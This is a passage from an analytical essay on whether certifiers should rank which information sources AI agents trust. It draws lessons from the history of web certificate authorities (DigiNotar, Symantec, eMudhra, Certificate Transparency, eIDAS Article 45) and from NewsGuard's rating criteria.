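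An uncertified agent therefore already applies a credibility ranking, usually one that nobody openly adopted. The ranking comes from training data, search indexes, licensing deals and crawler rules, most of which were created for other purposes. It is often reasonable, as the health and news audits suggest, and a certifier could easily produce a worse one. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that people on the margins are sometimes more credible than the official view. They conclude that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. A certifier would at least have to publish and defend its ranking. At present, a small newspaper that agents pass over has no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to.

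## The argument that certification concentrates power

A certifier's published ranking could become a problem of its own once most agents depend on it. The argument that certifiers would become gatekeepers has four premises:

1. Judging sources is expensive, so a few certifiers will supply most agents.
2. Developers will build those certifiers' lists into their agents as defaults, and users will seldom change them.
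3. Users don't see the sources that a list leaves out, so they can't notice its mistakes.
4. Excluded sources and dissatisfied users have few ways to challenge a list or get away from it.

If all four are true, a handful of certifiers will have wide and unaccountable power over what people believe.

### Why there would be few certifiers

Most of the cost of judging a source comes before anyone uses the judgment. An auditor who spends a week in a newsroom does the same work for one agent as for a billion, and passing the verdict to one more agent costs almost nothing. Industries with costs like these tend to have few firms. Bhagwat's *The New Gatekeepers?* reports that most cities in twentieth-century America could support only a handful of newspapers, and that three television networks dominated national news until cable arrived in the 1980s. A shortage of broadcast frequencies also limited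 the number of networks.

Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, explains why people accept gatekeeping. If a group checks information carefully before accepting it, its members can then take each other's word without repeating the work. An agent with a certified list of sources spares its user the same work.

Volunteers sometimes do this work, though, which challenges the premise. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare four older technologies meant to act for their users, including ad blockers and spam filters. Many ad blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of blocking rules that a small group of volunteers maintained with crowdsourced help. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the list and run their own version. AI could make judging sources just as cheap, since a model can read ten thousand corrections pages overnight.

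But EasyList became the standard even though anyone could copy it, and its maintainers sometimes took weeks or months to fix a wrongful block. Anyone can see whether a domain serves adverts, but reporters check their facts in private. If certifiers use AI to cut costs, most will probably use models from the same few developers. The premise therefore seems likely to hold for audits of a source's methods, but less likely to hold for judgments anyone can make from public evidence.

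### Whether people keep the defaults

The evidence on defaults comes from other fields. Gamba and colleagues describe research on robo-advisers, services that invest people's savings automatically. Even with their own money at stake, investors who had previously put everything into shares stayed at the platform's default of 50% shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it.

People do override defaults that annoy them. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, and most of them presumably chose to install it. But a newspaper missing from a list of sources doesn't interrupt reading the way adverts do, so the list is probably more like the investment portfolio.

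A more serious problem for the premise is that developers set the default and can drop a certifier at any time. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, after a break-in in 2011. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how social media companies borrow authority from outside experts while it suits them. After the 2024 US election, for example, Meta moved from outside fact-checkers to notes written by users. A certifier in this position has less power than it appears to have and a strong reason to please a few large customers, so much of the power would stay with the developers.

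### Whether anyone would notice a missing source

Users who never hear of a source have no sign that it is missing, though they may eventually discover a false answer by acting on it. Bhagwat writes that Americans in the network era had no opportunity to learn what broadcasters weren't telling them, such as President Kennedy's affairs or the CIA's secret coups under Eisenhower.

Ólafsson names the two errors that a gatekeeping group can make. "Knowledge deprivation" is wrongful exclusion, in which a member rejects something true and the others never hear it. A "poisoned well" is wrongful admission, in which a member lets in something false and the others believe it because they have lowered their guard. Stricter checks make both errors rarer, but they also make members trust the process more, so the remaining errors can do more damage.

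The philosopher Nguyen thinks people can easily escape a bubble of this kind, since they only need to come across the missing information. Ólafsson replies that it seems harsh to blame people for failing to search for something they don't know is missing. Agents probably make people less likely to search. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) uses the term "epistemic centralization" for the change from a search engine's ranked list, which shows competing sources, to a chatbot's single blended answer.

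Other people may notice an omission that users miss. An excluded newspaper may see its traffic fall, and a researcher can compare two public lists in an afternoon, which is much easier than finding the preferences a model learned in training. This objection is largely right, and it is a good reason to make certifiers publish their lists. Publishing them doesn't help everyone, because the newspaper will probably complain on its own site, which its former readers' agents no longer open, and a specialist who never had many readers may not notice the exclusion at all.

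### Whether anyone could contest it or leave

Gamba and colleagues conclude that email inboxes became much cleaner while the organised capacity to challenge spam filters collapsed. From the 1990s, volunteers kept shared lists of addresses that sent spam, and any mail operator could use them. The criteria were fairly open, and a blocked sender could argue in public for removal. The volunteers also made serious mistakes, sometimes blocking whole ranges of addresses and cutting off entire regions. Later, the big email companies came to rely on classifiers trained on private data, and senders get no explanation when a message fails to arrive. The main industry forum on delivery standards restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

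They acknowledge that the history doesn't show whether clean inboxes required this. They point out that uBlock Origin, an ad blocker that uses community lists, blocks far more on Firefox than Chrome's built-in filter does. That comparison is a little unfair, since Chrome tries to block only the formats that an industry coalition considers unacceptable.

A certifier could be more open than the email companies by publishing its reasons and hearing appeals. People have already fought over NewsGuard's ratings, which shows that public ratings can be challenged. Gamba and colleagues find that such challenges last when people can check the judgments against public evidence, they have independent software that can apply their own judgments, and the governing body keeps its decisions open to challenge. Losing one of these conditions can be enough to undermine those challenges. When Google restricted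 what Chrome extensions could do, EasyList survived, but Chrome could no longer apply it in full, and people who wanted full blocking had to change browser.

Leaving may be harder with agents. Existing laws and terms of service give platforms and cloud security companies almost unlimited discretion to block agents, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Many sites may refuse an agent that someone builds with their own list of trusted sources. Even when one dissatisfied user does leave, an excluded newspaper gains at most one reader.

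Costs and habits may well give a certifier broad power regardless of anyone's intentions. Certifiers, developers and governments can still make choices about appeals and exit that determine whether that power is also unaccountable.

### Whether certification would divide existing power

Search companies and model developers already decide which sources most users' agents find and believe. The long dispute over search neutrality, the principle that search engines should not favour their own services, concerns this power. Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, ways of gathering and weighing evidence could become more uniform, and knowledge outside the mainstream could lose influence. This could happen without any certifier. An outside certifier might therefore take some power away from companies that have too much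 of it.

A certifier takes power from a developer only if its approval helps a source, for example if the agent has to consider certified sources that its search engine ranked low. If a certifier can only refuse sources, a publisher has to get past the certifier as well as the search index and the model. Three independent filters that each wrongly exclude 2% of sound sources exclude 5.9% between them. The extra filter would also keep out more unsound sources, but a small publisher would face another veto.

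The certifier also has to be independent. Google helped found the Coalition for Better Ads, and its Chrome browser has enforced the coalition's standards since 2019. Google is also the largest seller of the advertising those standards cover. The coalition gave no formal representation to consumer groups or to the volunteers who maintain filter lists. A body like this makes a company's decision look like an industry consensus while leaving most of the power with the company.

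### One list or five

A numerical example shows when it helps to have several certifiers. Suppose there are 1,000 sound sources and 1,000 unsound ones, and each certifier wrongly excludes 2% of the sound sources and wrongly admits 5% of the unsound ones. If everyone used a single certifier's list, they would all lose access to 20 sound sources and have access to 50 unsound ones.

Now suppose there are five certifiers whose errors are independent, and each supplies a fifth of all agents. Each agent still misses 20 sound sources and admits 50 unsound ones, so the average user is no better off. But the chance that all five lists exclude a given sound source is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Almost every sound source therefore stays available to somebody, who can tell others about it. However, 22.6% of the unsound sources (1 − 0.95⁵) also get onto at least one list, although most of them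 are available to only a fifth of agents.

If every agent instead accepts any source that at least one of the five certifiers admits, agents lose almost no sound sources, but they can all use all 226 of those unsound ones, more than four times as many as with a single list. Requiring approval from at least three of the five works far better, letting in about one unsound source and excluding almost no sound ones.

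These results depend on the certifiers' errors being independent, which they may well not be. Certifiers could copy each other, buy the same data, use the same AI model or share a rule against anonymous authors. The last two columns of the table assume that half of each certifier's errors come from a cause that affects all five.

| Arrangement | Sound sources lost to all agents, independent errors | Unsound sources available to some or all agents, independent errors | Sound sources lost to all agents, half of errors shared | Unsound sources available to some or all agents, half of errors shared |
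|---|---|---|---|---|
| One universal list | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Five lists, agents split among them | 0 | 226 | 10 | 144 |
| Admission by any of the five | 0 | 226 | 10 | 144 |
| Admission by at least three of the five | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 |

If the certifiers share half of their errors, the chance that all five lists omit a sound source rises from three in a billion to one in a hundred, about three million times higher. A rule requiring approval by three certifiers then admits 25 unsound sources instead of one. The "any of the five" rule admits fewer unsound sources, but only because the lists overlap more. If the certifiers share all their errors, their five lists are identical.

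Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a general proof of this point about agreement. Applied to two certifiers, A and B, that both approve a source, it looks like this:

odds that the source is sound = prior odds × [P(A approves | sound) / P(A approves | unsound)] × [P(B approves | A approves, sound) / P(B approves | A approves, unsound)]

In the example, A approves 98% of sound sources and 5% of unsound ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 19.6. A source that began at even odds now has a 95% chance of being sound. If B judges independently, its approval multiplies the odds by 19.6 again, and the chance rises to 99.7%. If B copies A, the last term is 1 and the chance stays at 95%, however many other certifiers also copy A.

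Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail here if B tested several lists and copied the best one, because its choice would then be evidence that A's list is good. But the calculation seems right for a certifier that copies without checking. An agent would need to know how each list was made to tell the two cases apart.

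### What could make a gatekeeper legitimate

A certifier might claim authority because it is better than its users at judging sources. Users then need a way to recognise this without being experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they make, how many other experts agree with them, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

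A certifier is a meta-expert, meaning that it judges other experts, so having another body certify it does little to solve the problem, because someone must then judge that body. A certifier's interests are easier to check than its reliability, since anyone can ask who pays it and whether its customers include the sources it rates. Goldman cites a study that illustrates why such interests matter. Among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

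Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but anyone in the right place can see on the day whether it happens. Similarly, if a certifier published its decisions with dates, people could see years later which approved sources had misled them. This would reveal wrongly approved sources better than wrongly excluded ones, because few people would notice when a source they never see turns out to be right. Some philosophers are less hopeful than Goldman, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up the problem as he framed it.

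Consent is a weaker justification. The publishers of excluded sources haven't consented, and users who never open the settings haven't agreed to much. Explaining the list to those users may not change that. Gamba and colleagues cite research on automated financial advice in which legally required explanations sometimes raised people's trust without improving their understanding.

Competition would let people leave a bad certifier, but it may not reward accuracy. Bhagwat argues that Americans trusted the old networks largely because they had no alternative. He doesn't want social media companies to take over the networks' role, because they profit more from relevance than from truth and employ software engineers instead of journalists or subject experts. He cites, for example, the platforms' decision to label the Covid lab-leak theory as misinformation. A specialist certifier could hire journalists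 and subject experts, but its incentives might be no better. If users care as little about the quality of cited outlets as Yang's comparisons suggest, a certifier might win more business by being cheap or agreeable than by being accurate.

A public mandate can impose procedures that a private company might skip. Gamba and colleagues point to the SEC, the US financial regulator, which must take public comments on proposed rules and whose decisions the courts can review. Industry can still block a rule. The SEC proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to investment algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after companies opposed it. A government that helps choose which sources agents trust would also be judging its own critics. Companies may go further than the law requires to please a government. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives the example of Facebook in India, which suppressed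 posts about freedom for Kashmir that the constitution protected but the ruling party disliked.

Ólafsson sets three conditions under which a group can justifiably act as gatekeeper for its members. It must belong to a wider community of groups that exchange information, form its beliefs without other groups directly controlling them, and aim at truth by methods it believes to be effective. He thinks scientific research groups fit these conditions best, because other groups can correct one that goes wrong. By these standards, a single universal certifier would fail the first condition, and five certifiers that copied each other would fail the second. A certifier's position is also harder to justify than a research group's, because its list affects people who never joined the group.

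### Contest or common standards

Marchal and colleagues favour knowledge systems that are transparent, open to revision and not owned by a single entity. They want the rules to come from public participation rather than from AI developers alone, with public records of corrections and a way to seek redress. They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge vetted by people and maintained by groups of libraries and universities. A sanctuary is a kind of approved list, and somebody has to decide what goes in. Marchal and colleagues concede that protecting shared knowledge might require central moderation, but warn that standards of evidence vary between cultures. Their position therefore allows approved lists but rules out a permanent monopoly.

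Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, is more sceptical of central control. He argues that validating an automated misinformation filter is circular. Its builders can't know that it works unless they know that the items it catches are misinformation, and they can't know that unless they know that the filter works. Expert consensus doesn't solve this, because complete agreement is rare and experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts. The facts that will almost certainly never change, such as that the Sun is a star, are seldom the ones in political dispute. General tests of good science, such as whether others can replicate a result, can exclude sound research whose methods suit a particular setting.

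Williams would rather rely on human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and civil society groups, to challenge one another. They can explain, in terms a particular audience accepts, why a claim about vaccines is wrong, while a filter can only remove the claim. AI would be another fallible intermediary, as open to challenge as the rest.

The circularity is probably less severe than Williams suggests, because evidence that settles a claim often arrives later, as in Goldman's eclipse example. A certifier can learn from retractions, court findings and failed forecasts. But these come slowly, and for many disputed claims never, so Williams's warning still applies to a certifier that is confident about everything.

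His own proposal has a weakness that he calls the "symmetry problem". Bad intermediaries can imitate whatever good ones do to win an audience's trust. He thinks there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending otherwise is worse than admitting it. This weakness is more serious with agents than with human readers, because a propagandist can set up a hundred websites that look like separate intermediaries, and tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent may count each one as further support.

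Central standards have the most to offer here. Without a common way to establish who runs a site and whether two sites share an owner, an agent can't tell competing intermediaries from a single operator running several sites. A common standard also gives a small newspaper one set of rules to meet, and perhaps one place to appeal, instead of five. On many questions, people are content to let a recognised body decide. The *Texas Law Review* essay notes that the world accepted Pluto's demotion to a dwarf planet without a public inquiry. It favours rules requiring platforms to defer to institutions designed to produce certain kinds of knowledge. It adds that some groups, such as African Americans on whom medical researchers experimented, have good reason to distrust such institutions, and that the institutions need to change to earn their trust.

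Common standards can also cause certifiers to make the same errors. If five certifiers must all require a named editor, all five will exclude an anonymous engineer who correctly warns that a bridge is unsafe. The risk is smaller if the standard covers only ownership, signatures and appeals, and lets each certifier choose its own test of reliability.

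## What certificate authority failures show

The web already has a common standard for establishing who runs a site. Certificate authorities have vouched for websites since the mid-1990s, and browser makers have stopped trusting several of them after serious failures. No other scheme offers as much evidence about what happens when software everywhere depends on a small group of certifiers.

### How a browser comes to accept a site

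When a pharmacy sets up a secure website, its server generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. The pharmacy then applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking the pharmacy to put a particular file on the site. If the file appears, the authority signs a certificate that ties the public key to the domain name.

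When a customer visits, the server sends this certificate and shows that it holds the private key. The browser then follows a chain of signatures. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes this chain. The authority signs the pharmacy's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which it has signed with a root certificate that ships with the browser. The roots that a browser accepts make up its root store. If the chain leads to one of them and the certificate passes a few other checks, such as whether it has expired, the page loads. Otherwise the customer sees a warning.

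Any authority in the root store can vouch for almost any site. Even if the pharmacy picked a careful authority, someone who breaks into a careless one can issue a certificate for the pharmacy's domain, and the browser will accept it. Domain owners can publish a list of the authorities they use, and honest authorities check it before issuing, but an intruder can skip that step. Browsers therefore follow the "any of the five" rule from the earlier example, so security depends on the weakest authority.

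Suppose there are 100 authorities, and each year an attacker has a 0.5% chance of breaking into any given one. If the break-ins are independent:

P(at least one break-in per year) = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With a long list of authorities, each with a 0.5% chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in over ten years is above 99%. A shorter list lowers the risk, and the 43 owners of authorities that Hurst counts in Chrome's programme would give a 19% chance per year at the same rate. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and real break-ins aren't fully independent, because one attacker can go after several authorities. Fewer years would therefore have a break-in than the formula implies, but those years would have more of them.

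### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates to ordinary websites and to Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder used it to spy on people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and published an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), within a week and a final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a year later.

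The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Prins found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection, and a single login with a weak password that opened every certificate server. The intruder also left a signature that had turned up months earlier in a break-in at another authority, Comodo.

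DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after a routine automatic test that had stopped working was restored. It revoked the ones it could find, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It made no public announcement.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain. From 4 August 2011, an attacker used it to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran on a large scale, which probably exposed their emails and login details. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others they sampled belonged to proxies and anonymity services, which people in Iran may also have been using. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address and some old browsers left no trace in the logs.

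Revocation did little to protect users. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, including the false Google one. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar made the server reject all certificates except those known to be valid, in effect replacing a blocklist with an allowlist.

The public found out only because Chrome had an extra check for Google's certificates. On 28 August, almost six weeks after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was blocking Gmail. Most websites had no such protection. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Mossad. There may have been more, since the intruder had tampered with the logs.

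Removing DigiNotar caused further damage. The Dutch government first vouched for the branch that served government sites, so browser makers blocked only the commercial branch, according to Securelist's *Why Diginotar may turn out more important than Stuxnet*. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also reached the government branch's server. In the early hours of 3 September, the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted any DigiNotar certificate. The government could not guarantee the security of its own websites and told citizens to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

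Microsoft was about to release an update that would block every DigiNotar certificate. At the Dutch government's request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week to give officials time to replace their certificates, Forstrom (2011) writes in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*. Dutch users could install the update manually, but those who didn't had weaker protection that week so that public services could keep running.

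Investigators never proved that the intruder had issued a false government certificate, but they couldn't rule it out, so genuine government sites lost their certificates because of a certifier's failure. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames poor oversight and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage, among other things. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

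### Later removals

Later removals have been more orderly. The dates in this table are for Chrome.

| Authority | What triggered removal | Cut-off for new certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec (United States) | Years of certificates issued without proper checks | December 2017 | Stopped working in two stages, in April and October 2018 |
| Entrust (United States) | Repeated rule breaches and slow revocation | November 2024 | Valid until they expired |
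| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | Repeated rule breaches and broken promises to improve | July 2025 | Valid until they expired |
| eMudhra (India) | Eight signing keys that anyone could work out | November 2026 for its last root | Blocked at once under the eight keys, otherwise valid until they expire |

Google led the action against Symantec. In 2015 it found that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without its knowledge, and in 2017 an inquiry into a small batch of faulty certificates grew to cover at least 30,000. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert. Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that broke the industry's technical rules and was slow to revoke them, though it had suffered no known break-in. It later sold its public certificate business too.

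Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives similar reasons for removing Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. It cites compliance failures and unmet commitments, and concludes that the risk of keeping the two authorities was no longer justified. Google does not accuse either of vouching for an impostor. Hurst's blog post *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) defends the decision, arguing that authorities are rarely removed over a single incident and usually lose their place because they keep failing to find and fix the causes of their mistakes.

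eMudhra's failure was much easier to demonstrate. A private key should be an enormous random number, but one of eMudhra's was the number four, reports Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Anyone who worked out such a key could forge a certificate for any website. A researcher reported the problem to Google on 17 October 2026, and Google sent existing copies of Chrome a list of blocked keys that took effect without an update or restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). eMudhra said a script error had created the keys and that it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026).

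eMudhra also had another root, whose key nobody had shown to be weak. Google and others asked how the company had generated and handled its keys. It announced that it was leaving the business but did not convince Google that the problem stopped at the eight keys, so Google set a cut-off for that root too, as it explains in Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). The burden of proof was on the certifier, which seems right when one bad key can endanger every site on the web.

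Large authorities are harder to remove. In 2015, by Google's count, Symantec had issued nearly a third of the web's valid certificates, so removing it immediately would have put warnings on a huge number of honest sites. Sites got more than a year's notice, but in October 2018 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed the last step of the removal because over 1% of the top million sites still used Symantec's certificates. By contrast, eMudhra initially estimated that its customers had to replace only about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

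The web is still exposed to this problem. Hurst's figures imply that about 15% of all unexpired certificates depend on a single intermediate certificate at Google Trust Services, Google's own authority. If an attacker stole its key, browser makers would have to choose between breaking those sites and leaving everyone open to forgery while the sites replaced their certificates. Browser makers will therefore probably be more lenient with a large authority than with a small one that makes the same mistake. Size may also have helped Comodo survive its 2011 break-in, although Securelist thinks DigiNotar's main offence was keeping quiet about its own.

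### Public logs

Nobody outside DigiNotar could see which certificates it had issued. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers proposed after the break-in, makes certificates public. An authority submits each new certificate to independent logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to publishing the certificate, usually within a day. Chrome has required these timestamps on new certificates since 2018.

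The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't quietly change or delete them. Each log's operator regularly publishes a short hash computed from all its entries. If the operator altered an old entry, the new hash would be inconsistent with earlier ones, and anyone who had kept an earlier hash could prove it.

Domain owners, or companies they pay, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested. Researchers and browser makers search for authorities that break the rules. If this system had existed in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in the logs, where Google could find it, or leave it out and have browsers reject it.

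Logging makes false certificates easier to find if somebody checks the logs, but it doesn't prevent them, because a browser accepts a certificate as soon as the certificate has its timestamps. eMudhra's faulty certificates were public for about 18 months before anyone discovered the problem, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

The timestamps also make gradual removal possible. When Google sets a cut-off date, Chrome checks when a log first recorded the certificate, so an authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates. WoSign, a Chinese authority that browsers dropped after 2016, had backdated certificates to avoid an earlier rule.

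### Who controls the root stores

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the root stores that matter most. Google adds and removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion", according to its Chrome Root Store *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It also has sole discretion over which transparency logs count, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. In *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, Mozilla reserves the right to refuse an authority for reasons it hasn't listed.

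Shared rules limit this discretion somewhat. Authorities and browser makers agree on baseline requirements in an industry forum, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) acknowledges that no single organisation can grant exceptions to them. But Google can add stricter rules. From September 2027, for example, Chrome will generally accept at most two roots from each owner.

The latest example came on 3 December 2026, when Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from authorities that sign with P-256, a common type of key. Hurst estimates that 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such keys, and Google estimates about 25%. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will probably notice nothing, but one company has given much of the industry about three months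 to change how it works.

The public can't fully judge the reasons for Google's deadline. The day before, US agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in use, but Hurst notes that nobody has said publicly what the findings are. Secrecy is reasonable if publishing the details would help attackers, but it means everyone else has to take Google's word that the deadline is necessary.

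Google also has a conflict of interest, since it decides which authorities its browser trusts and runs one of them. In this case the rule affects Google most, because its authority issued about two thirds of the affected certificates. Hurst, who founded that authority, points out that Google was willing to impose the burden on itself. His estimate of the rule's reach also shows the value of public logs, which let an outsider check Google's figure within a day.

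Certificate authorities have little choice among the four root stores, because a public website needs a certificate that works in all the main browsers. Removal from Chrome alone is enough to ruin an authority's business. Users and companies can add or remove roots on their own devices, but a shop can't ask every customer to do that. In 2011, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike proposed that users choose whom to trust, which a later section covers.

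Browser makers have generally used this power well. They publish their reasons, discuss incidents in public forums and usually give sites time to switch to another authority. They also have a strong incentive to decide well, because users who lose money to a forged site may blame the browser. But a good record doesn't make browser makers accountable, and some European lawmakers wanted a say in these decisions.

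### The dispute over Article 45

In 2021 the European Commission proposed changes to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise a type of certificate that names the person or organisation behind a website, and to display that name clearly. Certificate authorities supervised by EU member states would issue these certificates. Browser makers had recently stopped showing company names next to web addresses, partly because most users ignored them.

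Supporters argued that people have a right to know who they are dealing with online, and that audited authorities under public supervision can tell them. They also objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European certificates to trust. An authority could meet every EU legal requirement and still be left off Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

Mozilla, Google and several hundred security researchers opposed the draft. They warned that browsers would have to accept any authority a member state approved and couldn't impose stricter security rules on it. A government that controlled such an authority could intercept traffic beyond its own borders. This fear had some basis, because in 2019 Kazakhstan had told its citizens to install a government root certificate that made interception possible, and browser makers blocked it.

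The DigiNotar case supports both sides. The Dutch government vouched for its own branch of the authority and had to reverse itself within days, which is a good reason not to force browsers to accept a government's assurance. But the government had public duties that browser makers did not, and a legitimate interest in keeping tax and other services running while it replaced the certificates.

The final regulation, which took effect in May 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the certificates and display the identity information, but a recital in the regulation's introductory text lets them secure connections with the technology they consider most appropriate. They can also take precautionary measures against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. If the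 supervisor investigates and lets the certificate authority keep its status, it asks the browser to lift the measures.

The compromise makes sense if browsers can keep identifying a website's owner separate from securing the connection. A European technical standard allows this by putting the identity information in a second certificate, while an ordinary one secures the connection. A bad government-approved authority could then cause browsers to display a false company name, but it couldn't intercept traffic. The name could still mislead people who take it as a sign of honesty, as many did with the padlock.

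### What carries over to information sources

People can prove that a certificate is false. If a log shows a certificate for google.com that Google never requested, Google is best placed to say so. Anyone with the right software could confirm that eMudhra's keys were weak. No one can settle a newspaper's reliability this way, because its editors and critics will disagree and the evidence may take years to arrive. Discretion like the browser makers' would be much harder to accept in such disputes, especially political ones.

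Google removed Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as trusted certificate authorities on a judgment about their overall conduct, but that judgment rested on breaches of written rules, which other people could look up. A certifier of news sources could work in a similar way. If a newspaper had agreed to correct documented errors within 30 days and failed to do so, withdrawing its certificate for that failure would be easier to defend than withdrawing it for being "unreliable". But a careful propagandist could follow all the rules.

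Exclusion also does much less harm on the web. If browsers stop trusting a site's certificate authority, the site can get a certificate from another, often free and within minutes, without changing its content. A newspaper that fails one certifier's test of reliability may fail the others' for the same reason. When a browser rejects a certificate, the visitor sees a full-page warning, whereas an agent can skip an uncertified newspaper without telling anyone.

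Public logs would be useful for source certificates, but a direct copy of Certificate Transparency would miss wrongful exclusions. Web logs record the certificates that authorities issue, because the main danger there is wrongful admission. A log of source certificates should also record refusals and withdrawals, with reasons, so that researchers could find sources that were wrongly excluded. Somebody would have to pay people to read the log, because an obvious fault can remain in public view for a long time, as happened with eMudhra's certificates.

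An agent that accepts a source on any one certifier's approval is also only as safe as its weakest certifier. A careless certifier of news would do less damage than a compromised web authority, which lets an attacker pose as any site, because the bad sources it let in would still appear under their own names. Agents could limit the damage further by accepting each certifier only for particular subjects or countries. Google is making a similar change in Chrome by phasing out roots that also serve other purposes, such as secure email, so that each root is used only for websites.

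Short-lived certificates are also worth borrowing. Google prefers them to revocation, partly because attackers can block online checks. The maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will reach 47 in 2029. If source certificates expired quickly, an agent that never checked for withdrawals, like the tools that kept accepting Nikon's revoked certificates, would still soon stop trusting a withdrawn one. A program can recheck control of a domain in seconds, but nobody can audit a newsroom every 47 days. The certifier could renew certificates automatically between full audits unless the outlet changed owners or stopped publishing corrections.

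The eIDAS compromise suggests one way to limit agent developers' power over certifiers. A developer could suspend a certifier immediately in an emergency but would have to give written reasons to an outside supervisor, who could ask the developer to reinstate it. If the supervisor were a government body, however, it would be ruling on who may certify news sources, and governments have far more to gain from influencing that than from influencing who certifies a pharmacy's domain name.

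## What disputes over news ratings show

Since 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has been in dispute with NewsGuard over who may judge news sources. NewsGuard is a company whose own analysts score news outlets. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), a project of the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, instead has outlets assess themselves against a published standard and offers them an outside audit. Wikipedia's editors and ordinary readers also rate sources, as a later section describes.

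### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria. An analyst trained in journalism examines a site, looks into its ownership and financing, and passes or fails it on each criterion. The points for the criteria it passes add up to a score out of 100.

| Criterion | Points | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 | Visitors risk being seriously misled on important topics |
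| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 | Regularly quoting clearly false claims without noting that they are false |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 | Publishing no corrections in the past 12 months |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 | Choosing news stories to suit an undisclosed point of view |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 | Headlines that often don't match the article |
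| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 | Naming the owner only in the terms of service |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 | Marking paid articles with a vague phrase such as "From Our Partners" |
| Disclosure of who is in charge | 5 | No named editor |
| Names and details of content creators | 5 | Authors who often use pseudonyms |

If a NewsGuard analyst expects a site to fail any criterion, the company asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the rating, and the company publishes it with a "Nutrition Label", a written explanation that includes examples and the publisher's reply. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable and those that score from 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions". It describes satire sites and platforms where users post their own material but doesn't score them. The company has rated 38,742 sources,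 including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the FTC.

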